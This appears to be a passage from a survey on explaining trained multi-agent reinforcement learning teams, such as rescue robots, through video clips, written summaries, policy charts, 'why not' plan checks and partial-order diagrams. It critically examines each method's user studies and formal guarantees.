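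Automatic methods also don't settle how many stages there are. *Learning from the Test* (2026) grouped the runs of single agents by similarity and found that the number of "behavioral patterns" depended on how different two runs had to be to count as separate. For one simulated walking robot, the number was in the hundreds even at the loosest setting. OpenAI's count of six stages probably also depends on how finely the researchers divided the training.

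People also still have to interpret each cluster. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) automatically divided a foraging agent's behavior into states and found that one state often coincided with predators, "suggesting an evasive or scanning behavior". The recordings alone did not show which of these two different behaviors it was.

Researchers can test a claim about why agents do something by intervening on the agents. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) builds human-readable concepts into each agent's policy, so that a researcher can change one agent's estimate of a concept and watch what happens to the whole team. This requires agents designed for it, whereas MOHBA works on recordings of any team.

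Omidshafiei and colleagues used no human participants. They looked at the clusters themselves and described what they saw, as Baker and colleagues had done with videos. The method's score for reproducing actions doesn't show that the clusters help with prediction either, because the method computes an agent's code from the whole recording, including the actions it then has to reproduce.

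## Search-and-rescue robots: summaries and simple questions

The 2022 paper by Boggess, Kraus and Feng describes a program that explains a trained team of rescue robots to people who didn't train it. The program uses recordings of the team to draw a chart of which robot does which task, and in what order. It also writes one-sentence answers to questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" People who used these explanations answered many more questions correctly than people who used simpler explanations. But the chart can show a sequence of events that the team rarely, or possibly never, follows.

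The program adapts ideas from research on single agents, where a common kind of summary is a short video.

### Picking video clips of one agent

Watching an agent from start to finish takes a long time, and much of it is dull. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Their program makes a short video of the moments when the agent's choice matters most. It scores the importance of a state s as

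I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward defined in the opening section, and the maximum and minimum are over all the agent's possible actions. If two streets lead to the same arrival time, the choice between them scores close to zero. Whether to leave the highway scores high, because missing the exit causes a long delay.

The program ran each agent through 50 games and kept the five most important states. It cut a 40-step clip around each one, ending ten steps after it. After choosing a state, it skipped the next 50 states so that clips would not overlap. The most important moments in a game are often alike, so Amir and Amir also made a version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It compares each new candidate with the most similar clip already in the video and keeps the more important of the two, so the video can show more varied situations.

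The videos showed three agents that played Ms. Pac-Man after 200, 400 or 2,000 games of training and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched videos of two agents, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned ten cents each time they chose the better one. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a right choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips from the agent's games, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. People who saw the first clips did worst at choosing between the weakest and the strongest agent, which should have been the easiest choice. The strongest agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and people thought it was reckless. In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest choice, between the two weaker agents.

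People's confidence did not reliably show whether they were right. When they compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents in the first experiment, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see only a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

The test was whether people could pick the stronger agent, which they can do without knowing what either agent will do next. The clips are also chosen using the agent's own Q-values, so a badly trained agent's clips may leave out the situations that matter. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability can have similar HIGHLIGHTS videos if they agree on which states are important and act alike in them. According to *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), experiments show that people's interpretation of a policy depends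 heavily on which clips they see.

The importance score would be less useful for teams. Amir and Amir warn that the score may not make sense when an agent has many possible actions, because it depends on the worst action, which the agent would never consider. A team of three rescue robots has 125 joint actions, and in almost any state at least one is likely to be terrible, so most states could look important.

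### Written summaries

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) replaces the clips with text. Its program, also called SySLLM, uses hand-written rules to describe each step of a game in words, for example that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left and moves forward. It then gives the descriptions of 50 games to a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, and prompts it to summarize how the agent behaves. If the descriptions are too long for the model, the program summarizes them in parts and then summarizes the summaries.

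The model writes a different summary each time, so the program generates several and converts each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It keeps one at a moderate distance from the average. Summaries close to the average tend to be general, and those far from it focus on details of particular games.

In the user study, 192 people watched a two-minute video of an agent that had to find a key and unlock a door. They then rated a written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of the same agent, and 75.5% preferred the written one. In a second task, each person saw one kind of summary and picked which of three short videos showed the agent it described. Both groups did better than guessing, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. People who read the text were more confident about one of the three agents. As in the Ms. Pac-Man and retirement studies in the opening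 section, people's preferences were not a good sign of what helped them. The three agents were very different (one efficient, one short-sighted and one acting at random), so the task may have been too easy to show a small difference in understanding.

A written summary can be false, whereas a clip shows something that happened. Graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning watched two minutes of each agent and wrote their own summaries for comparison with SySLLM's. On average, SySLLM covered 84% of the students' points, and the students supported 84% of SySLLM's, with partial matches counting half. All the students rejected one of its claims, that an agent in a maze frequently checked for walls. The students had seen much less of the agents than the language model had, so some points they did not support may have been true.

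All the agents in these studies worked alone. A written summary of a team would also have to describe who works with whom, and nobody has tested whether SySLLM can do that reliably.

### From recordings to 63 states

In the main example from Boggess and colleagues, a drone and two ground robots must rescue a victim, put out a fire and remove an obstacle. As in the opening section's example, the rescue takes the drone and one ground robot. Removing the obstacle takes both ground robots. Any robot can put out the fire, but a wall and the obstacle block the way to it. A robot can detect a task only from a neighboring cell.

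To summarize the trained team, the program replaces the detailed state with six yes-or-no features for each robot, recording whether the robot detects each of the three tasks and whether it has completed each one. The three robots' features have 262,144 possible combinations, but the team reached only 63.

The program runs the trained team and translates every recorded step into a transition from one abstract state to another, labeled with the joint action the robots took. It estimates the probability of each transition by counting how often it occurs. The abstraction has 577 transitions. The program needs only recordings, so it can in principle work with any training method and any network.

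The user chooses the features, and the explanation omits anything the user leaves out. These six features include a robot's position only when it is next to a task, so no answer can mention that the drone went around the wall to the north.

### The chart

Sixty-three states and 577 transitions are still too many for a person to read, so the program looks for the most probable path from the start to a state where all the tasks are complete.

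The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. To find the most probable path, the program gives each transition a length of −log(probability) and runs Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network. The shortest route is also the most probable because the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, and likelier steps get shorter lengths. For example, three steps of probability 0.8 have a total length of 0.67 and a product of 0.51. Two steps of probability 0.7 have a total length of 0.71 and a product of 0.49, so the program chooses the three-step path.

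The path in the example has eight states. The program keeps only the moments when a robot completes a task and draws this chart:

| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Victim | | Fire |
| Ground robot 1 | | Obstacle | |
| Ground robot 2 | Victim | Obstacle | |

The drone and ground robot 2 rescue the victim, the two ground robots remove the obstacle, and the drone then fights the fire. When two robots have the same task in the same column, they did it together. The program detects this because both received a reward for the task at the same step.

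The charted path always ends with every task complete, so a team that fails one mission in three could get the same chart as a team that never fails. Amir and Amir, by contrast, wanted their videos to include failures. In their second experiment, participants often recognized the weaker Ms. Pac-Man agent because a clip showed a ghost catching it.

### "When", "why not" and "what"

To answer questions, Boggess and colleagues adapted a method that let people ask a robot about its behavior, from Hayes and Shah's *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017).

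To answer a question such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?", the program sorts the abstract states into target states, where the team takes that action at least some of the time, and non-target states, where it never does. Each state is a row of yes-or-no values. The program then uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a method for simplifying logical formulas, to look for a short condition that is true of every target state and false of every non-target state.

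The algorithm drops values that make no difference. If the team rescues the victim whenever the drone and ground robot 1 detect it, whether or not ground robot 2 does, the algorithm removes ground robot 2's value from that condition. A template then turns the remaining condition into a sentence.

The program answers "why not" questions with the same algorithm but groups the states differently. The only target state is the one the person asked about, and the non-target states are those where the team does take the action. The resulting condition describes how the target state differs from the non-target states. "What" questions need no simplification. The program finds the states that match the person's description and lists what the robots do in them.

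When Boggess and colleagues first applied this method to a team, the answers were often odd or incomplete, so they added a relevance filter. The filter uses rules that people write down in advance, such as the rule that a rescue takes the drone and a ground robot. For a question about a rescue, it keeps only the features about the victim and only the joint actions in which a ground robot helps the drone. These are the answers for the example team, with and without the filter:

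| Question | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| When does the drone rescue the victim? | When it detects the victim and ground robot 1 is not detecting the fire, or is not detecting the obstacle | When it and either ground robot detect the victim |
| Why don't the ground robots remove the obstacle in this state? | Ground robot 1 does not detect it | Neither ground robot detects it |
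| What does the drone do when it detects the victim? | It can rescue the victim, move or wait | It is most likely to rescue the victim |

The unfiltered "when" answer probably fits the recordings because a ground robot beside the fire is usually not beside the victim. The answer separates the target states from the others, but the fire has nothing to do with the rescue. With only 63 states to fit and 18 values to choose from, many irrelevant conditions would fit equally well.

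The filtered answers are clearer, but they have problems of their own:

- The requirement for a ground robot's help comes partly from the rule that people wrote, so a reader can't tell how much of the sentence describes what the team learned.
- A "when" answer includes every state where the team ever takes the action. If the drone and a ground robot both detect the victim but rescue it only one time in 20, the answer is still that they rescue it "when" they detect it.
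- The "because" in a "why not" answer reports a difference between states. The program does not move a ground robot next to the obstacle to see whether it would then remove it.
- "Most likely" may mean less than it seems to. In the appendix, Boggess and colleagues give a procedure that discards irrelevant actions before it counts the rest. If rescuing is the only action relevant to a victim, the drone is "most likely" to rescue even if it usually waits.

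The last problem would be easy to fix by counting every action and printing the percentages, for example "rescues 70%, waits 20%, moves 10%".

### Larger teams

The filter also saves time. The worst-case work for the Quine–McCluskey algorithm grows roughly as 3 to the power of the number of yes-or-no values. For the example team, the filter cuts these values from 18 to 6, which reduces the worst case from about 390 million to 729. A fourth robot with the same six features would raise the unfiltered figure to about 280 billion.

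Boggess and colleagues timed the program on a laptop with rescue robots, warehouse robots that deliver items, and agents that collect food. They stopped any attempt that took longer than an hour. These are the times for "when" questions:

| Task | Robots | States | Transitions | Time without the filter | Time with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 63 | 577 | 0.07 s | 0.001 s |
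| | 4 | 732 | 5,048 | Over an hour | 0.03 s |
| | 5 | 839 | 4,985 | Over an hour | 0.07 s |
| Warehouse | 2 | 8 | 62 | 0.003 s | 0.003 s |
| | 4 | 16 | 387 | 3.3 s | 0.08 s |
| | 19 | 114 | 1,500 | Over an hour | 3.9 s |
| Food collection | 2 | 5 | 13 | 0.001 s | 0.001 s |
| | 4 | 15 | 355 | 3.6 s | 0.001 s |
| | 9 | 482 | 5,841 | Over an hour | 0.2 s |

Without the filter, "why not" questions timed out for the same four teams. The program drew every chart in under a second, including the one for 19 warehouse robots.

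Larger teams raise problems besides speed. The filtered "when" answer for five rescue robots has ten clauses, which is a lot for one sentence. The recordings may also contain too little data, because Boggess and colleagues evaluated each team for at most 10,000 steps. If each step supplied one transition, the four-robot rescue team's 5,048 distinct transitions occurred about twice each on average, which is too few to estimate their probabilities well.

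### What people could answer

Boggess and colleagues recruited 116 people through university mailing lists and paid bonuses for correct answers. Each person answered two questions using the chart and two others using an animation of the same most probable path. They also answered six questions using filtered answers and six using unfiltered ones.

| Explanation | Average number correct |
|---|---|
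| Chart | 1.8 of 2 |
| Animation | 0.9 of 2 |
| Filtered answers | 5.2 of 6 |
| Unfiltered answers | 2.3 of 6 |

The score for the unfiltered answers is about what people would get by guessing. If all the questions followed the samples in the appendix, four of the six were yes-or-no and two had six options, so random guesses would average 2.3 correct answers. In effect, the study shows that the filtered answers did better than explanations that seem not to have helped.

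People rated the chart and the animation much more similarly than the scores would suggest. On a five-point scale, they rated the chart significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. The animation had slightly higher averages for understanding, reliability and trust. Boggess and colleagues think people liked seeing the robots move. Participants rated the filtered answers significantly higher than the unfiltered ones on all seven qualities.

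One sample question about the chart is which robots are required to remove an obstacle. The chart shows only which robots removed it on one path. This is enough to answer the question when the team has exactly two robots that can remove it. If the team had three, someone who read the chart correctly could wrongly conclude that one particular pair was required.

The chart and the animation also showed the same path, so comparing them could not reveal whether that path was typical of the team.

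### A most probable path can be rare

The path for the four-robot rescue team is 23 steps long. Boggess and colleagues do not report its probability, but if each step had a probability of 0.9, the team would follow the whole path in about 9% of runs. With the same probability per step, it would follow an eight-step path in about 43% of runs. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) describes the chart more cautiously, as a summary of one possible execution.

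The 9% figure somewhat understates how common the chart is, because many paths can produce the same chart. If the drone detects the victim a step earlier or later, the path changes but the order of tasks may not, so a chart can be common even when each path that produces it is rare.

The same fact can also make the chart misleading. Suppose the most probable path, at 9%, has the drone fight the fire last, and five other paths, at 8% each, have ground robot 1 fight it. The chart will show the drone fighting the fire, although ground robot 1 is more than four times as likely to do so.

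Another possible problem is that the 2022 program ignores how often the team chooses each joint action when finding the most probable path. Boggess and colleagues do not specify in the 2022 paper which total they divide by to get the probability of a transition. The 2023 paper defines this probability as the chance of reaching the next state given the current state and the joint action. Under that definition, if the team took a joint action only once in 100 visits to a state, the transition that followed would have a probability of 1.

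A simpler summary would avoid these problems. The program could draw the chart for each recorded run, count how often each chart appears, and show the most common one with its share of the runs, including the runs that failed.

### A path can join runs that never met

The abstraction can also contain a path that no run followed. Suppose that in every run of an imaginary team the drone and ground robot 2 rescue the victim and the two ground robots remove the obstacle, but the order and the last task vary:

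| Order of the first two tasks | Who fights the fire | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Victim, then obstacle | Drone | 30% |
| Victim, then obstacle | Ground robot 2 | 30% |
| Obstacle, then victim | Ground robot 1 | 40% |

Once both tasks are complete and while no robot is next to the fire, all these runs are in the same abstract state, because the features can record which tasks each robot has completed but not the order. From that state, ground robot 1 fights the fire in 40% of runs, and each of the other robots does so in 30%. From the initial state, the team rescues the victim first in 60% of runs.

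Assuming the steps in between are certain, the most probable path in the abstraction is to rescue the victim, remove the obstacle and have ground robot 1 fight the fire, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. This sequence never occurs in the actual runs. The most common actual sequence occurs in 40% of runs, but its probability in the abstraction is only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

Boggess and colleagues call the abstraction sound because every transition in it matches at least one recorded decision, and they call the chart sound because it comes from the abstraction. Each transition is therefore possible on its own, but a sequence of them may not be possible in a single run. The 2023 paper also assumes that such sequences are possible when it treats a path through the abstraction as proof that the team could behave that way.

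The path may also be physically impossible. A robot that crosses four empty cells changes none of the features, so the team stays in the same abstract state for all four steps. Dijkstra's algorithm skips these repeated states because they can only make a path less probable. The resulting path can show robots completing tasks sooner than they could drive to them, although the order of the tasks may still be right.

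Boggess and colleagues could have checked for both problems by searching the recordings for a run that matches the chart, but they do not report doing so. They could also add features, such as the order in which the team completed its tasks, so that different runs no longer share a state. This would spread the recordings over more states and make every probability less certain, so the team would have to run longer.

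## Search-and-rescue robots: why not a different plan?

Someone who sees a chart of the robots fighting the fire first may ask why they don't clear the obstacle first. The 2022 program can't answer that, because it answers "why not" questions only about a single situation. In 2023 Boggess and colleagues described a program that takes the user's own order of tasks, checks whether the trained team would ever follow it and, if not, lists the reasons. The lists helped people judge new plans. However, the program can wrongly report that the team can follow a plan, and it bases a "cannot" on very few trial runs.

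### What people ask about plans

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people three plans made by an automated planner and collected 168 questions. About 90% had the form "why this rather than that?". In 75 questions, the most common type, people asked why an action was in the plan at all. In another 35, they asked why the planner chose one action over another in a given situation. Only ten questions were about the order of two actions, and 14 were about timing. Order may matter more in trained teams, which the study did not cover, because one robot's unfinished task can hold up another robot.

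When a user asks why the planner didn't choose a different plan, Krarup and colleagues add the user's wish to the problem as a constraint and run the planner again. The user can then compare the two plans and ask another question. A trained team has no planner to run again, and retraining it under a new constraint would produce a different team. The 2023 program therefore checks only whether the team, as trained, ever does what the user has in mind.

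### From a question to a formula

The paper's example has three robots, numbered I to III. Plan A is the team's own plan and plan B is a user's alternative:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | Fire (II and III) | Obstacle (I and II) | Victim (I and III) |
| **Plan B** | Obstacle (I and II) | Victim (I) | Fire (II and III) |

Users can ask about a partial plan, such as why robots I and II don't clear the obstacle before robot II puts out the fire alone. This question leaves out the rescue, which could come before, between or after the two named tasks and could be done by any of seven groups of robots, so it covers 21 complete plans, not counting ties. A "no" rules out all 21, but a "yes" requires only one of them to work, and the program doesn't identify which one.

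The program turns the question into a formula in PCTL*, a logic for statements about what happens over time in a system that involves chance. For three tasks the formula is

P>0 [ ◊(τ₁ ∧ ◊(τ₂ ∧ ◊τ₃)) ]

Each τ names a task and the robots that complete it, ∧ means "and", and ◊ means "eventually". The formula means that the team has a nonzero probability of completing τ₁, then τ₂, then τ₃. In standard temporal logic, "eventually" includes the present moment, so two tasks that different robots finish at the same step also count as in order.

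A model checker then searches every path through a model for one that satisfies the formula. The model is the policy abstraction from the previous section with fewer features, since each state records only which robots have completed which tasks. For the smallest rescue team, it has 28 states and 127 transitions.

### Guided rollouts

If the model checker finds no such path, the abstraction may be missing something the team can do, because it contains only what the team did in the recorded runs. The program therefore runs the team more times, in what the paper calls guided rollouts.

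The program scores each point on each path by how many of the user's tasks the path has matched so far. A path that breaks the user's task order scores minus infinity, and the program stops following it. The program starts with the highest-scoring points and breaks ties in favor of those with the fewest samples. At each point, it picks a recorded situation and lets the team carry on from there for up to 50 steps. It does this ten times, adds the results to the abstraction and checks the formula again.

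Starting partway through a plan can save a lot of work. Suppose the team does the first task as asked in one run out of 100, and then does the second in one out of ten of those runs. Seeing both would take about 1,000 runs on average from the beginning, but only about ten from a point after the first task. Runs can't start partway through Plan B, because no recorded run matches even its first task.

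### Explaining, repairing and checking again

If the second check also fails, the program explains the first task that fails, changes the user's plan to fix it and checks the changed plan. It repeats this until the plan passes. Plan B takes three rounds:

| Round | Plan checked | Fails at | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obstacle (I and II), victim (I), fire (II and III) | Obstacle | Fighting the fire must come before removing the obstacle |
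| 2 | Fire (II and III), obstacle (I and II), victim (I) | Victim | Robot I needs robot III to help rescue the victim |
| 3 | Fire (II and III), obstacle (I and II), victim (I and III) | Nowhere | None needed |

In round 1 the program finds the states in which the team has just removed the obstacle. It uses the 2022 program's Boolean minimization to find a condition that distinguishes them from other states. In the example, the condition is that robots II and III have completed the fire task and robots I and II have completed the obstacle task. A robot can complete at most one task per step and robot II has completed both, so the fire task must have come earlier. The program turns this into a sentence and moves the fire task to the front of the plan.

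When several conditions are possible, the program picks the one closest to the user's plan, so that each repair is small. The repairs may still add up to more change than necessary, because the program fixes one failure at a time. In the example, the repaired plan is plan A, the one the user was questioning.

The word "must" in the first explanation is stronger than the evidence, which shows only that every recorded removal of the obstacle came after the fire. The fire may block the way to the obstacle, or the robots may be able to clear the obstacle first but have learned not to. The explanation would be the same either way, but an operator would want to know which is true, because retraining could change the order only in the second case.

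### When "yes" is wrong

According to Proposition 1 in the paper, the team can follow the plan if the program returns "yes". The proof relies on every transition in the abstraction coming from a recorded decision. But, as the previous section explained, the abstraction can join parts of runs that never reached the same actual state.

The proposition does hold for plans of two tasks, apart from ties. The last step of the path is a recorded moment when the right robots for the second task completed it, and the right robots for the first had already completed theirs. So in at least one real run, the robots completed both tasks in that order.

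The argument fails with three tasks, because the state before the last task shows that the first two are complete but not which came first. In the previous section's imaginary team, ground robot 1 fights the fire only in runs where the team removed the obstacle before rescuing the victim. If a user asks about a plan to rescue the victim, then remove the obstacle, then have ground robot 1 fight the fire, the program will find a path and answer "yes", although no recorded run followed that plan. All the queries that Boggess and colleagues timed had at least three tasks, so this error was possible in every one, though they don't report whether it occurred.

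The program could avoid the error by searching the recordings for a run that matches the plan before it answers "yes". It could then show that run to the user, who would also learn which of the 21 plans the team follows.

### What "cannot" rests on

The paper also claims in Proposition 1 that when the program doesn't answer "yes", its explanations are correct and complete. The proof shows that the repair loop always ends, but not that the team never follows the user's plan. Elsewhere the paper makes a more cautious claim, that with enough rollouts of sufficient length, the program can call a plan infeasible "with high probability".

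Ten rollouts of at most 50 steps are a small sample, adding at most 500 steps to an evaluation of up to 10,000. If the team would follow the user's plan in 5% of rollouts, ten rollouts would miss it 60% of the time. At 1%, they would miss it 90% of the time, and it would take about 300 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. If the plan takes more than 50 steps to recognize, these rollouts might never reveal it.

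The paper's definition of feasibility is also a problem, because it counts a plan as feasible if at least one possible run of the policy follows it. A neural policy that picks actions at random according to its probabilities usually gives every action some chance, however small, so the team could in principle follow any plan the simulator allows through a long string of unlikely choices. Under the literal definition, nearly every claim that the team "cannot" do something it only habitually avoids would be false, and the mistaken "yes" above would be true but useless.

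A frequency would be more useful to the user than either answer. Anyone can check a claim like "The team did this in 0 of 300 runs" by running the team again, and the claim doesn't suggest that the alternative is impossible.

### Run times

Boggess and colleagues timed one feasible and one infeasible query for each of 12 teams. These are the results for the largest team in each task:

| Task | Agents | Tasks in query | States | Feasible query | Infeasible query |
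|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 5 | 5 | 445 | 24.4 s | 89.8 s |
| Food collection | 5 | 5 | 152 | 4.5 s | 20.5 s |
| Warehouse | 4 | 8 | 1,089 | 21.7 s | 85.2 s |
| Pressure plates | 9 | 5 | 132 | 1.4 s | 126.8 s |

In the pressure-plate task, some agents stand on plates to hold a door open while the others go through. That team has the fewest states in the table but the slowest answer, probably because the Boolean minimization uses one yes-or-no value for each combination of agent and task. There are 45 such values for the nine agents and 32 for the warehouse robots. For the smallest rescue team, the program took 0.8 seconds to answer the feasible query and 2.2 seconds to answer the infeasible one.

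Two minutes is fine for an engineer reviewing a team after a mission, but slow for someone asking several questions in a row.

### What 88 people could answer

In the user study, 88 people saw plan A, plan B and an explanation of why the robots could not complete plan B. They were then asked whether the robots could complete a plan C, and could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". The researchers chose all the queries in advance, so participants did not ask their own.

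Each person answered four questions using the program's explanations and four using a baseline adapted from a method for single agents. The baseline explained only the first failure in a plan and sometimes missed that a task needed two robots. For plan B, it would give the reason about the fire but not the one about the victim.

People averaged 3.1 of 4 questions right with the program's explanations and 0.6 of 4 with the baseline, which is worse than guessing. The missing failures can't fully explain the low baseline score, because two of the four questions were about plans with only one failure. Even if all the correct baseline answers came from those two questions, people got them right less than a third of the time.

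Asking people to judge a new plan comes closer to testing prediction than the questions in the 2022 study did. But the question began "Based on the given explanations", so it mainly tested whether people understood the text. On the paper's sample screen, plan C is the same as plan A except that robot I rescues the victim alone. The explanation says robot I needs robot III's help with the victim, so the answer is "no". People who saw the baseline explanation, which mentions only the fire, had no way to work that out. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers ran the team to check the answers.

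The ratings differed far less than the scores. On a five-point scale, people rated the program's explanations slightly but significantly higher for understanding, satisfaction, detail and actionability. Ratings for completeness, reliability and trust were not significantly higher. The completeness result is striking because the baseline left out failures by design. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people couldn't tell because they didn't know how many failures a plan had. They also think people learn little about how reliable the robots are from explanations about missing preconditions.

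### Can people check the logic themselves?

The people in that study never saw a formula. Some researchers argue that people can read formulas well enough to check them directly. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* by asking 62 people whether a set of rules would guarantee that the blue team won a capture-the-flag game on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), which can state, for example, that an agent must reach a square within a certain time. People could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed plans in which blue lost.

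The average score was 45%. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Many participants leaned toward that answer, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose, perhaps because they stopped looking once they found one plan that won. The 13 people who knew formal logic well scored somewhat higher, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

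Each participant saw some rules as formulas, some as decision trees and some in English. People preferred the English, but it made no significant difference to their scores. So plain language does not seem to be why people did well with the sentences in the robot study. Those readers only had to apply one or two stated conditions to one plan, because the model checker had already checked the possible plans, whereas Siu and colleagues' participants had to consider every plan the rules allowed.

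Siu and colleagues found a similar result when they reanalyzed data from an earlier experiment with a related logic. People were better at judging whether one particular run satisfied a formula. The comparison is imperfect because those participants had training in logic and only two answers to choose from.

So people can use the sentences if they are right. But an operator who wants to know whether a list of them rules out every dangerous plan faces the harder task again.

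Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to make that task easier by having people build examples. Before answering that a set of rules was valid, participants in two of the three groups had to draw three winning runs that obeyed the rules. To answer "invalid", they had to draw one losing run that obeyed them. These groups averaged 66% and 67% correct, against 62% for the third group, which drew nothing, but the difference was not significant. This time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The groups that drew runs also took about twice as long.

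When the rules were invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have produced runs that obeyed the rules. They understood the rules well enough to follow them, but three winning runs don't prove that every run wins. The program makes a similar mistake when it outputs "cannot" after ten rollouts. One participant had a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and looking for a way it could succeed.

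### Asking in your own words

The 2023 program accepts only ordered lists of tasks, so a user can't ask what would have happened if robot III had broken down, or why the robots took so long. Two systems from 2025 use language models to accept more varied questions.

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, used a language model to run experiments in a driving simulator and answer questions such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?". The model sends the simulator commands, such as removing a vehicle or making it turn at a certain moment, and receives a text description of what the other vehicles do. After up to ten rounds it writes an answer. In one case, the model wrote that vehicle 0 stayed in its lane when vehicle 1 did not merge, so the merge had caused the lane change.

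The 2023 program looks for an alternative in what the team does unprompted. A simulator can instead force the alternative and show what follows, which is closer to what many people mean by "why not?". For the rescue team, it could make robots I and II clear the obstacle first and then hand control back to the policy. The team might finish late or fail altogether, and either result would be a reason not to choose that plan. But forced actions may put the robots in situations they rarely met in training, where they could do badly for reasons unrelated to the plan.

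The evidence so far is thin. Gyevnár and colleagues tested ten traffic scenarios with up to five vehicles, which followed planning algorithms rather than trained networks. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated the explanations in place of human participants and used them to pick a vehicle's goal and next action from four options each. It also rated explanations that the same models wrote without the simulator.

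With the simulator, all five models' explanations scored higher for correctness. But the researchers reported the best-rated explanation from all the rounds, chosen partly by the same correctness score, so some of that gain probably comes from the selection. The prediction results don't have this problem to the same degree, and they are mixed:

| Model that wrote the explanation | Goal, without simulator | Goal, with simulator | Action, without simulator | Action, with simulator |
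|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 70B | 45% | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 55% | 68% | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

With no explanation, Claude picked the right goal 56% of the time and the right action 53% of the time. Simulator-based explanations from two of the five models therefore made its predictions of the next action less accurate than having no explanation. The percentages are consistent with a set of 22 questions, so a 14-point gap would be only three questions.

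The language model also chooses which experiments to run, and it can choose badly. Around the seventh round, Llama tended to remove a vehicle unrelated to its earlier tests and then base its explanation on that result alone. Gyevnár and colleagues say it is unclear how the method would scale to tasks such as warehouse routing, which can have many more agents.

*TalkToAgent* (2025) gives the language model a more limited task. The model matches a question in ordinary language to one of several existing explanation tools, then describes the result in words. Some of these tools compare the agent's behavior with a different action, a different style of behavior or a different policy.

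A language model could do the same for the 2023 program by turning "why not clear the obstacle first?" into a formula. But this would add a new source of error, because the model might choose the wrong robots or order, and the program would then correctly answer a different question from the user's. Siu and colleagues' results suggest that users would not reliably catch such mistakes by reading the formula, even in English. Showing the plan as a small chart, like plan B above, might work better, since users would only have to compare it with the plan they had in mind.

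## Robots that act without a central controller

The 2022 and 2023 programs build their explanations from joint states, which record what every robot in the team has done up to the same moment. Robots that act independently may leave no such record, because each one logs only its own observations, actions and rewards, and it may be impossible to line the logs up afterwards. The 2025 paper by Boggess and colleagues describes a program that uses the separate logs to draw a diagram containing only the orderings they support. Its answers distinguish what "must" happen before a task from what "may" need to. People answered more questions correctly with these explanations than with a baseline, but for one warehouse team, every condition in the program's answer was a "may".

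### Why there may be no single order

*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) explains that in the usual mathematical model of teams without a central controller, agents cannot explicitly share information, and each chooses its actions based on its own history of actions and observations. These separate histories may not show which of two robots finished its task first.

*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) addresses the same problem in networks of computers. It uses three rules to decide whether one event came before another. Events on one machine follow that machine's own order, sending a message comes before receiving it, and if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c. When these rules don't connect two events, neither counts as earlier, so the order is partial. The robots send no messages, but a task that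 takes two robots can link their logs in the same way, because it appears in both. Everything robot 1 did before the joint task came before everything robot 2 did after it.

Timestamps are an imperfect substitute. Rutgers University's *Logical clocks* explains that computers' clocks drift apart between corrections, so comparing two timestamps cannot show for certain which event came first. But Lamport also derived a limit on how far apart synchronized clocks can drift. If the robots' clocks agree to within a second, timestamps can order two tasks that finish a minute apart. Many real teams could therefore recover more of the task order than the 2025 program assumes.

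Even a perfect clock would show only the order in which the robots acted in one run. If nothing makes robot 1 wait for robot 2, the order may change in the next run.

### Building the diagram

The program turns each robot's log into a list of the tasks it completed, using the rewards and changes in what the robot observed. It then combines the lists into a Hasse diagram, a drawing of a partial order in which an arrow from one task to another means the first came earlier.

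This invented run has four robots and four tasks: a fire (A), an obstacle (B), a victim whose rescue takes three robots (C), and stairs to check (D).

| Robot | Its own list | Arrows the program adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, then C | Start → A, A → C |
| 2 | B, then C | Start → B, B → C |
| 3 | C | Start → C |
| 4 | D | Start → D |

The program creates a node for each task the first time it appears in a list. When it reaches C in robot 2's list, the node already exists, so it adds robot 2's name there. The names on a node show which robots worked together on that task. This assumes that robots sharing a task complete it at the same moment.

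Finally, the program removes redundant arrows. Start → C is one, because the path start → A → C already puts C after the start. That leaves five nodes and five arrows. A and B both come before C, but no path connects A and B, so either could have come first. D could have come at any point. Eight complete orders fit this diagram, leaving aside ties, whereas the 2022 chart would have shown one.

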